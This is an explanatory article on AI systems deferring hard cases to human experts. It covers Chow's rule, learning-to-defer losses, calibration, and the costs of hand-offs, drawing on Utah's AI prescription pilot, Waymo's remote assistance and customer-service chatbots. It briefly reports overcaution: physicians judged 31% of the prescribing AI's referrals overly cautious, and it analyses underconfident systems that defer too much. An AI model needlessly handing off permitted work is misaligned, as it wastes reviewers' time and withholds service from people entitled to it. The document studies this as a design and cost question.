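# Deferring Hard Cases from AI Systems to Human Experts: What Hand-Offs Cost and When Selective AI Stays Useful

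## What does it mean for an AI system to hand a case to a human?

An AI system hands a case to a human when it leaves the decision to a person instead of giving an answer. Designers build systems this way because a model that is right on nearly all routine cases may be wrong on a large share of the unusual ones, and a person can often do better on those. Researchers call this selective prediction, the reject option or learning to defer, among other names, and it is used in medicine, content moderation and driving. Each case handed over takes up someone's time, so a system that hands over too many saves little work.

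In January 2026, for example, Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. According to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026), a patient picks a past prescription from a list and answers clinical questions. If the system finds a refill appropriate, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy. If the answers point to a complication, or the patient needs new lab work, the request goes to a human doctor.

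TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system sent 28% of requests to a doctor in this way over the first five months. Physicians judged 69% of those hand-offs appropriate and 31% overly cautious, so about 9 in every 100 requests reached a doctor needlessly. The system also made the opposite mistake. It recommended renewal for the other 72% of requests, but in 9% of those cases, or 6 to 7 in every 100 requests overall, the reviewing physician wanted more information first.

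The physician reviews behind these figures are a weak standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. When a second physician looked at the renewals the first had held up, the two disagreed in most cases. The 72% is also only an estimate of the share of requests the system would have settled alone, because a licensed practitioner must authorize every request in the pilot's opening phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three further pilots, one of which covers first prescriptions for acne.

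### The basic terms

A model abstains when it gives no answer on a case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a model should sometimes abstain. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot determine the right answer from the information it has. For example, two patients with identical records may have different illnesses, and more records of the same kind will not help the model tell them apart. The second is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or the population has changed.

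Ambiguous cases and novel cases call for different methods of detection. A filter that runs before the model can compare each new case with the training data and stop unfamiliar ones. It is little help with ambiguous cases because it has no information about where the model makes mistakes. A check that runs after the model can use the model's output to catch ambiguous cases, but it is only as good as its measure of confidence. Designers can also train a single model to either predict or abstain, which lets the two functions adapt to each other but takes more work to build.

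To defer is to abstain and pass the case to a human or another resource. The result then depends on how well the recipient decides, which a model that merely abstains can ignore. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, illustrate this with a model that detects melanoma and does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Abstaining on those cases looks prudent. But if the doctor who receives them is even worse at spotting non-pigmented melanoma, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as

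L = E[ (cost of the model's answer) × 1{model answers} + (cost of the expert's answer) × 1{case deferred} ],

where E is the average over all cases and each 1{…} equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. Every case incurs exactly one of the two costs. The expert's cost can include a fee for the expert's time as well as the damage from the expert's mistakes.

Most systems decide whether to defer by giving each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A neural network that sorts inputs into categories typically gives each category a positive score, and the scores add up to one. The simplest measure of confidence is the largest of these scores. The system answers when confidence reaches a set level, called the deferral threshold, and otherwise hands the case to a human.

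Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, about nine in ten are correct. A model can rank its answers correctly from most to least reliable and still be badly calibrated. For example, it might assign 99% confidence to easy cases and 97% to cases it gets wrong half the time. The ranking is correct, but the 97% figure greatly overstates the model's accuracy. Correct ranking is enough to pick out the hundred most doubtful cases of the day, and it is all that Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) require of a confidence score in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Weighing the chance of an error against the cost of a review also requires confidence figures that are accurate or that someone has corrected against past results.

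Two quantities describe how a selective system performs. Coverage is the share of cases that the AI handles itself, and the deferral rate is the rest. Selective risk is the error rate on the cases the AI does handle. If g(x) is 1 when the system answers case x and 0 when it abstains, then

coverage = E[g(x)] and selective risk = E[error(x) × g(x)] / coverage.

An experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv shows how coverage and selective risk trade off. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and it misclassified about 6.5% of the validation images. They used half of those images to choose a threshold meant to hold the error rate to 1%, with at most one chance in a thousand of exceeding the bound their method computed. On the other half, the network answered 78.6% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong. That error rate excludes the 21.4%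 it left unanswered, so a low selective risk is not very informative without the coverage.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on it. An operator can fix the highest acceptable error rate and maximize coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize errors. A hospital with a safety target would start from the error rate, while a company with a small review team would more likely start from coverage.

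### From the reject option to learning to defer

The formal study of abstention goes back at least to C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which described the best rule for rejecting cases in pattern recognition and related the error rate to the rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based model, which assigns a penalty to rejections as well as mistakes. Selective classification, which El-Yaniv and Wiener developed in 2010, replaced the penalty for rejection with a limit on risk or coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred this approach because penalties are often hard to specify, and gave the example of a car's autopilot disengaging. Neither approach modelled the person who would take the rejected case. Madras and colleagues did so with learning to defer, which trains the deferral rule on data about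 both the model's and the expert's errors. They proved that the cost-based method is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every case. Mozannar and Sontag then supplied a training objective that needs only samples of the expert's past decisions. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its optimum matches the best possible division of cases. Later work, such as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), handles several experts at once.

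### Three arrangements that look alike

Most of this research assumes that the AI decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a human. According to Mozannar and Sontag, content moderation on large platforms works roughly this way. An algorithm removes plainly inappropriate content, and human moderators screen the remainder. Nobody reviews the cases the AI keeps, so coverage, the share of cases the AI decides, is also the share of human decisions saved.

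People also speak of selective AI when a human decides every case and the system sometimes withholds its advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, study when to show a person supporting information, such as a model's prediction. They define the value of information for a case x as

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x),

where r₀ is the person's expected loss without the information and r₁ the expected loss with it. The value can be negative, since advice sometimes confuses people or draws them into relying on it too much. Given a cap on how often the system may show anything, the best policy shows the information where its value is highest, and never where the value is negative. In two user studies this policy did as well as or better than letting participants choose when to see the information, depending on the task. People may have followed the advice less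 when it arrived unasked.

In such a set-up, withholding advice on 28% of cases doesn't reduce the number of decisions humans make, though it may save the cost of producing the advice and prevent some mistakes. Doctronic's pilot started close to this arrangement, with a doctor who decided every request and always saw the AI's recommendation. The plan is to move toward the other arrangement. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the second phase the company will check a 10% sample of cases.

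An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, can also pause partway and ask a human. For example, a software agent reorganizing a database might work for an hour and then stop before it deletes a table of customer records. Deferring in the middle of a task or conversation is called escalating. Utah's agreement with Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, lists when the system must escalate. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must immediately pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. The list does not include low confidence. Even if the system is quite certain that a patient is pregnant, it must escalate, because people wrote the rule in advance.

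The person who takes over an escalated task receives half-finished work and has to find out what has happened so far. Escalation is also harder to count, because a single task can produce several escalations. The person may finish the task, or may answer one question and hand it back to the agent, which can then escalate again. The escalation rate per task can therefore differ widely from the rate per step for the same agent.

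### What can receive a deferred case

An AI system usually hands a case to a human expert, though the technical literature uses "expert" more broadly. Mao and colleagues use it for both a person with specialized knowledge and a larger pre-trained model that is more accurate and costs more to run. The mathematics is the same for both because each has an error rate that varies from case to case and a cost to consult.

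A database search or a further medical test differs from a hand-off because it returns information and somebody still has to decide. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, describe a system that jointly chooses who should take the case and what extra information that recipient should see, such as retrieved documents, the output of a software tool or further details of a suspicious transaction. The cost of each combination is the expected loss from the final answer, plus the recipient's fee, plus the fee for the information. For a given recipient, a source is worth using exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee.

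The best person to receive a case can change when the system can pay for more information. For example, a generalist might err on 20% of some group of cases unaided but only 5% with a lab result, while a specialist errs on 10% with or without it. If both doctors charge the same and the test is cheap, the system should send the case to the generalist with the lab result. A system that compared the doctors only on the original file would choose the specialist.

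### A worked example: 1,000 cases a day

An invented service puts numbers on these ideas. It receives 1,000 cases a day, and its AI sorts them by confidence into four bands.

| Band | Cases a day | AI error rate | Expected AI errors a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| B | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| C | 120 | 15% | 18 |
| D | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.6% | 66 |

A wrong answer in any band costs 100 units, and handing a case to an expert costs 8. The experts are always right and always available, so no queue forms. The operator also knows the exact error rate in each band, whereas a real operator would have to estimate it from past cases whose correct answers later became known.

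If the AI handles everything, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 6.6%. The 66 expected errors cost 66 × 100 = 6,600 units a day. If experts handle everything, there are no errors, and 1,000 reviews cost 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 units. Coverage is then zero, and selective risk is undefined because the AI has answered no cases.

Full automation costs 1,400 units a day less than sending every case to experts, even though it produces 66 wrong answers and the experts produce none. If a review cost less than 6.6 units, sending every case to experts would be cheaper. The errors are unevenly spread. Band D has 8% of the cases and 32 of the 66 errors, while band A has 60% of the cases and 6 of the errors.

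## When does it pay to defer a case?

Deferring a case is worthwhile when the AI's answer has a higher expected cost than the expert's. If the expert is always right, an operator can work this out from the probability that the AI is right, the cost of an error and the cost of a review.

### An expert who is always right

Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is right, c_w the cost of a wrong answer and c_r the cost of a review. If the AI answers, it errs with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If the expert takes the case, the cost is c_r. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

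c_r < (1 − p) × c_w.

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c_r / c_w.

Researchers call this Chow's rule. In the running example, the threshold is 1 − 8/100, or 92%. An answer with 92% confidence has an 8% chance of costing 100 units, so its average cost is 8 units, the same as a review.

| Band | Cases a day | Chance the AI is right | Expected cost of the AI's answer | Cost of a review | Cheaper choice | Daily cost |
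|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| A | 600 | 99% | 1 | 8 | AI | 600 |
| B | 200 | 95% | 5 | 8 | AI | 1,000 |
| C | 120 | 85% | 15 | 8 | Expert | 960 |
| D | 80 | 60% | 40 | 8 | Expert | 640 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | | 3,200 |

The service now costs 3,200 units a day, compared with 6,600 when the AI answers every case and 8,000 when experts do. The AI answers 80% of cases (its coverage) and gets 2% of those wrong.

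Only the ratio of the review cost to the error cost matters, so the operator can state both in dollars, minutes or any other unit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question, where c is the review cost divided by the error cost. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and defers in between. With c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes", so the system only needs to know that the probability exceeds 0.8. If c is above one half, the system never defers, because a random guess is wrong half the time and so has a lower expected cost than a review. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for review costs that can differ between cases.

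DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that 1 − c_r / c_w is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost when confidence is perfectly calibrated. The threshold is unique only if some cases have confidence levels close to it. The running example has no cases with confidence between 85% and 95%, so a threshold of 90% would produce the same decisions and the same cost of 3,200 units.

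### When the expert can also be wrong

Suppose now that the expert errs on 1% of band A, 3% of B, 10% of C and 25% of D, and that an expert's error costs as much as the AI's. Write e for the probability that the expert is wrong on a case. Deferring pays when the AI's expected error cost exceeds the review cost plus the expert's expected error cost:

(1 − p) × c_w > c_r + e × c_w.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the same rule as a threshold on confidence p, with a case deferred when p < 1 − e − c_r / c_w. Any increase in the expert's error rate e lowers the threshold by the same amount.

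| Band | Expected cost of the AI's answer | Review cost plus the expert's expected error cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 1 | 8 + 1 = 9 | AI |
| B | 5 | 8 + 3 = 11 | AI |
| C | 15 | 8 + 10 = 18 | AI |
| D | 40 | 8 + 25 = 33 | Expert |

Only band D should go to the expert. An operator who kept using the 92% threshold would also defer band C, losing 3 units on each of its 120 cases.

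| Policy | Reviews a day | Errors a day | Daily cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No deferral | 0 | 66 | 6,600 |
| Defer C and D (the rule for a perfect expert) | 200 | 48 | 6,400 |
| Defer D only (the rule for a fallible expert) | 80 | 54 | 6,040 |

The cheapest policy makes six more errors a day than the one it replaces. Reviewing band C would prevent those errors, which cost 600 units, but the reviews would cost 960. Deferral also becomes much less valuable, saving 560 units a day with this expert compared with 3,400 with a perfect one.

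If the expert is fallible, it can be right to defer cases the AI is more confident about and keep those it is less confident about. Suppose the expert erred on 5% of band C and 35% of band D. Deferring a case from C would cost 13 units, compared with 15 if the AI kept it, while deferring one from D would cost 43, compared with 40. The AI should then keep its most doubtful cases, because the expert errs on them nearly as often and the review adds its own cost. No single threshold on the AI's confidence can produce that division.

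Deferring a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested how reviewer errors affect a system that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They weighted a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. Reviewers had to be right more than 93.05% of the time to raise accuracy. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

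Because a miss cost so much, the model had to be very confident to decide a day without review. The system therefore sent reviewers many days that the model had probably judged correctly. When reviewers were right only 70% of the time, adjusting the deferral rule for their true accuracy cut the cost from 1.99 to 1.56 review units a day and the deferral rate from 44.0% to 36.8%. These reviewers erred equally often on easy and hard days, which may not be true of real experts.

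### Learning the rule from past decisions

An operator rarely knows the expert's error rate on each kind of case. Learning to defer estimates it from past cases that carry both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The system has two parts: a classifier h, which answers cases, and a rejector r, which decides who answers. With errors counted as one unit each, the loss of the whole system becomes

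L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + (1{m ≠ y} + c) × 1{r(x) = 1} ].

Here x is the information about a case, y the correct answer, h(x) the classifier's answer and m the expert's answer. The rejector's output r(x) is 0 when the AI answers and 1 when it defers. The number c is the review cost as a fraction of the error cost, 0.08 in the running example. As before, E is an average and 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The rejector that minimizes this loss follows the rule for a fallible expert.

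Finding that rejector is hard. Training usually adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce the loss. But a small change to h or r normally changes no decision, so this loss stays flat until a decision flips, and then it jumps. Where the loss is flat, there is no way to tell from it which direction to adjust the weights.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that a better training method may not remove the difficulty. They considered classifiers and rejectors that are linear rules, which split the cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Even when some pair of these rules makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair that does clearly better than a coin toss, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Standard methods efficiently solve the corresponding problem without the option to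 defer.

Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimize. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag, the model gives a score to every possible answer and one more score to "defer". A standard formula turns the scores into positive shares q that add up to one. The loss on a training case is

−log q(y) − 1{m = y} × log q(defer).

The q(y) term falls as the correct answer's share grows. The q(defer) term counts only when the expert was right, and it falls as the share for deferring grows. The system then takes the action with the largest share.

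For example, suppose the classifier's best answer to a group of cases is right 85% of the time and the expert is right 90% of the time. With unlimited data, training would give that answer a share of 0.85/1.9, or 45%, and deferring a share of 0.90/1.9, or 47%. The system would therefore defer, which is correct if reviews are free. With a review cost of 0.08, the AI should keep these cases, because the expert's advantage is only 0.05. Developers can add the review cost to the cost of deferring before they train the system.

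This surrogate is Bayes-consistent, which means that as its loss approaches the lowest possible value, so does the true deferral loss. The guarantee assumes that training can search over every possible rule. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues found that earlier consistent surrogates could fail badly with linear rules, even when a perfect linear pair existed. They proposed a surrogate that finds the perfect pair in such cases, a property called realizable consistency.

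Mao and colleagues extended both guarantees to several experts, though some of their results need extra assumptions. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes their consistency analysis of learning to defer as the most general its authors know of.

Consistent surrogates can still train badly. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, trace several faults to making answers and experts compete for shares of one total. If three experts are each right 90% of the time in the example above, the shares become 0.85/3.7 and 0.90/3.7. The order is still correct, but the gap has halved, even though the extra experts don't change the best decision. One attempted fix rewards only the highest-scoring expert who was right on each case. It also lowers the scores of other experts who were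 right, so the system may never learn to use a specialist in rare cases.

Their own method estimates the probability of each answer separately from each expert's probability of being right. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing images, it beat the multi-expert form of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons. Because the probabilities are separate, an operator can also factor in review costs after training, which helps when those costs change.

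A simpler approach trains the classifier first, as if no expert existed, and fits the rejector afterwards. However, a classifier with limited capacity may use that capacity on cases the expert would handle anyway. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) showed that the possible loss shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the rejector. Training in stages can also use cases that no expert has looked at, which are usually far more plentiful. It is probably the better place to start for an operator with a capable model and a few hundred expert decisions.

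### What miscalibration does to the threshold

The 92% threshold is right only if 92% confidence means a 92% chance of being correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out the effect of a constant bias. If the AI reports p + μ when its true chance of being right is p, it defers when p + μ < 92%, that is, when p < 92% − μ. An overconfident AI (μ > 0) defers too little, and an underconfident one defers too much.

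In the running example with a perfect expert, if the AI overstates its confidence by 8 points, it reports 93% on band C and keeps those cases, which raises the daily cost from 3,200 to 4,040. If it understates its confidence by 4 points, it reports 91% on band B and needlessly defers those 200 cases, which raises the cost to 3,800.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. Their argument looks at what happens when the effective threshold t rises slightly. The cost changes at the rate

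f(t) × [c_r − (1 − t) × c_w],

where f(t) measures how many cases have a true probability near t. Below the best threshold the bracket is negative, so raising t saves money. Above it the bracket is positive, so raising t wastes money.

An operator who knew that the bias was always 8 points could raise the threshold by 8 points. Bias is rarely that consistent, so it is more practical to try different thresholds on past cases and keep the one that would have cost the least.

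Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, show that this works as well as any recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence scores. The order may also be wrong, for instance when a model is overconfident about only one kind of answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

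In the river study, Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule, applied to the model's own confidence, with a second model that they trained to predict errors from six kinds of warning signal. On their main river model, which was well calibrated, Chow's rule had the lower loss, at 0.416 review units a day against 0.567 for the error predictor. On a deliberately overconfident model, the loss was 1.478 with Chow's rule and 0.566 with the error predictor. Across 12 other models, each method did better on six. Most of the error predictor's advantage seems to come from correcting the confidence scores, because a simple recalibration that took account of the predicted answer did about as well on average.

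Recalibration can make these corrections without changing the model's answers. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9 to 3.3 percentage points. It left every predicted severity class unchanged, so the model's accuracy stayed the same.

### Why accuracy misjudges a model that can abstain

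Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, argue that accuracy and the F-score are poor guides to the worth of such a model. The F-score combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Both measures assume that the model answers every case. The alternative they propose, building on the paper by Casati and colleagues, sets the value of a deferred case at 0, a correct answer at 1 and a wrong answer at −k. The average value per case is

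V = (1 − ρ) × [α − k × (1 − α)],

where ρ is the deferral rate and α the accuracy on the cases the model answers. A value below zero means that the operator would do better to send everything to the experts. For a calibrated model the best threshold is k/(k + 1).

This is Chow's rule in different units. In the running example, a correct AI answer saves a review worth 8 units. A wrong answer also saves the 8 units but costs 100, for a net loss of 92. So k is 92/8, or 11.5, and the threshold is 11.5/12.5, or 92%. Full automation has a value of 0.175, and deferring bands C and D has a value of 0.6. Full review costs 8,000 units a day, so these values equal savings of 1,400 and 4,800 units a day.

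Accuracy corresponds to k = 0, where a wrong answer is no worse than a deferral, and few operators are in that position. For the rest, accuracy can mislead. The running example's AI is 93.4% accurate, while a hypothetical rival that is always right on 800 cases and right half the time on the other 200 is only 90% accurate. With a perfect expert, however, the rival can defer its 200 doubtful cases at a total cost of 1,600 units a day, half the cost of the more accurate AI.

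Good calibration isn't enough either. An AI that reported 93.4% confidence on every case would be perfectly calibrated on average, but the operator couldn't use its scores to choose which cases to defer. Confidence scores also need good discrimination, which is Casati and colleagues' term for how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

Sayin and colleagues tested the argument on hate speech, clickbait and product reviews. Two hate-speech models had nearly identical F-scores, 0.626 and 0.621, but at k = 8 their values were 0.27 and −1.08, so the first was useful and the second was much worse than no model. On electronics reviews, the language model SieBERT was right 84.2% of the time and a version of GPT-3 was right 82.0% of the time. At k = 8, SieBERT's value was −0.40 and GPT-3's was 0.13. Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, was right 76.2% of the time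 and had a value of 0.05.

Badly placed thresholds explain part of this result. The experiments applied k/(k + 1) to raw confidence scores, although the formula assumes calibration. When the researchers recalibrated the models they had tested first, nearly all the negative values disappeared, and the value of the worse hate-speech model rose from −1.08 to zero. Choosing by accuracy still led to the wrong model in some cases. At k = 10 on electronics reviews, recalibrated logistic regression had a value of 0.098, compared with zero for a more elaborate model with 80.8% accuracy. The argument doesn't depend on these particular models, which are now old. A more serious limit than their age is that the measure gives every deferral the same value, so it ignores differences in how well experts handle different cases.

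### When errors do not all cost the same

All of these calculations assume that the operator can state one error cost and one review cost for every case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain or depend on the context. In the running example, a rough estimate of the error cost is enough. With a perfect expert and a review cost of 8, deferring bands C and D is the best policy for any error cost between about 53 and 160 units.

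Errors with unequal costs are a bigger problem. Suppose the service answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs treatment. A missed case (a wrong "no") costs 190 units and a false alarm (a wrong "yes") costs 10. In each band, half of the AI's answers are "yes", and a "yes" is as likely to be wrong as a "no". The average error therefore still costs 100 units. As before, experts are always right.

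With a review cost of 8, the AI should defer a "no" whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 8/190, or 4.2%. It should never defer a "yes", because a false alarm costs only 2 units more than a review and the AI's "yes" is always more likely right than wrong. The system therefore defers the 200 "no" answers in bands B, C and D. It defers as many cases as before, but the daily cost falls from 3,200 to 2,500.

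The operator can also change the AI's answer. In band D, a "no" has a 40% chance of being wrong. Answering "yes" instead has a 60% chance of causing a false alarm, so its expected cost is 6 units, which is less than the cost of a review.

| Policy | Reviews a day | Daily cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI gives its most likely answer to everything | 0 | 6,600 |
| Defer below 92% confidence | 200 | 3,200 |
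| Separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" | 200 | 2,500 |
| AI answers everything, but says "yes" whenever that is cheaper | 0 | 2,600 |
| Choose the cheapest of "yes", "no" and deferring | 160 | 2,420 |

A more cautious AI with no experts costs 2,600 units a day, less than the service with a single 92% threshold. Adding experts to the cautious AI saves only another 180 units. The hardest case to settle automatically has a 5% chance of being a true "yes", and either answer to it has an expected cost of 9.5 units. If a review cost more than that, deferring would not reduce the expected cost of any case.

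*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives, in general form, the review cost below which deferral beats a model that has already adjusted its answers to the unequal costs.

The same effect appears in the river study. The error predictor's deferrals reduced the system's cost by 78.4% compared with a model that gave its most likely answer. But a model that issued warnings more readily, with no reviewers, cost 0.596 units a day. Compared with that model, the error predictor cost only about 5% less, at 0.567, and Chow's rule cost 30% less, at 0.416. A claim about how much deferral saves is therefore hard to interpret unless the automated alternative also accounts for the unequal costs.

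Learning to defer can also account for some errors being worse than others. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a fraud detection system that weighs missed fraud and false alarms differently. With simulated teams of nine analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

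Operators often can't say what an error costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) works without that figure by limiting how many cases of each class the system may reject. Such limits still imply error costs. In *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for fraud detection research, the goal is to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate cases, which implicitly sets the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. Likewise, an operator who pays 8 units per review and defers every case below 95% confidence is acting as if an error cost 160 units.

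Errors of the same kind can also differ in cost. Lonkar gives the example of software that reads financial documents, where a wrong letter in a paragraph matters far less than misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. With a review cost of 8 units, the threshold is 60% for an error that costs 20 units and 99.92% for one that costs 10,000. A system that reads both kinds of field needs a separate threshold for each, or an estimate of the cost of an error in every case.

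## What does one hand-off cost?

The review cost of 8 units in the running example stands for everything that follows from handing one case to an expert. The expert's working time is only part of it. The operator may also pay the expert to read what the AI has already done, to recover from the interruption and to wait for cases to arrive. The customer or patient loses time, and if the AI tried the case first, the failed attempt cost something too. Written out,

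c_r = w × (t_work + t_read + t_resume) + v × t_wait + a + s.

Here w is the expert's pay per minute. The three times in brackets are the minutes the expert spends deciding the case, reading up on it, and getting back into the interrupted work. The customer waits t_wait minutes, and each minute costs v. The AI's failed attempt costs a, and s is the hand-off's share of the pay for idle time.

An operator who leaves out some of these parts will defer too much. If the operator in the running example counted only 4 of the 8 units, the threshold would rise from 92% to 96%, and they would send band B to the experts, wasting 600 units a day.

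Human time can cost more than running the AI. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026) reports an example from the consultancy McKinsey in which human oversight often makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of an AI agent's customer-service task at a bank. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up 20% to 25%. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any particular bank's spending. At those proportions, halving the price of tokens would cut the variable cost by 10% to 12.5%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut it by 35% or more.

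### Reading what the AI has done

Customer service software usually gives the person who takes over a conversation some record of it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three products. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The paper found no evidence that the person taking over from any of these products understands the material.

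The available measurements come from AI models taking over from other AI models, so they are only a rough guide to human experts. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents picked up programming tasks another agent had left unfinished. Agents that received the full record of the earlier work needed 57% to 59% fewer steps than agents that received only the code. Written notes reduced the number of steps by 20% to 46%. The records did less to raise the share of tasks the agents solved.

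A full record can also be expensive to use. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) compared giving a stronger model the raw history of a task with giving it a compact hand-off. The stronger model took about the same number of steps either way, but with the raw history each step cost 2.2 times as much for Claude models and 1.6 times as much for GPT models. This is probably because a language model has to process the long history again at every step. A human expert reads it once, so the extra burden should be smaller, but the reading time could still matter when the decision itself takes only a minute or two.

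### Interruptions and idle time

A hand-off that arrives while an expert is busy also slows the expert's other work. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* cites a workflow analysis which found that radiologists are interrupted every 12 minutes on average during business hours. In the paper's own experiment, radiologists took significantly longer over a scan when they were interrupted. Eye tracking showed that this was because they remembered less well which parts of the image they had already searched.

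A log of minutes spent on deferred cases would not include this loss, because it falls on the case the expert was reading before. Even in a laboratory, it is hard to tell when an interruption starts. In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, a phone call sent radiologists to a second case, but some kept examining the first while listening to the message. The researchers therefore started timing only when the second case opened. Software agents that keep stopping to ask questions can cause the same loss for the people who supervise them.

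An operator can avoid interruptions by employing experts who only handle deferred cases, but it then has to pay them while they wait. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, staffs its remote assistance in 12-hour day and night shifts so that help is available at any hour. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time. They serve 3,000 cars that give more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 paid hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride.

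On many rides, the help itself takes much less than 1.8 minutes. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that an exchange typically lasts seconds, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. Waymo does not publish the number of requests per ride, so outsiders can't work out how much of that time is idle. Some of the 70 agents also have other duties, such as handling collisions and arranging towing.

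When experts have idle time, the cost of a hand-off depends on whether the operator is deciding where to send a case or how many experts to employ. If 6 of the 8 units in the running example are wages owed whether or not a case arrives, deferring one more case to an idle expert costs only the other 2. The AI's answer in band B has an expected cost of 5, so handing over a band B case is worthwhile. When the operator decides how many experts to employ, all 8 units count, and band B does not justify the extra staff. A system could therefore use a higher threshold in quiet hours, as long as the extra cases don't form a queue.

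### What a failed attempt costs the customer

If the AI recognizes a hard case at once, the customer loses little. Service chatbots usually try to solve the problem first. Let b be the minutes a customer spends with the chatbot, f the chance that it fails, and H the total time it takes to wait for a human and be done. Customers who start with the chatbot can expect to spend b + f × H minutes, compared with H if they go straight to a human. The chatbot is quicker on average when

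b < (1 − f) × H.

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, surveyed 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Chatbots resolved 34% to 42% of requests, and human agents resolved 79% to 87%. More than three quarters of chatbot users waited less than a minute to start, compared with at most a third of people who contacted a human. If a chatbot fails 60% of the time, and reaching a human and finishing the request takes 15 minutes, trying the chatbot first saves time on average when the chatbot takes less than 6 minutes.

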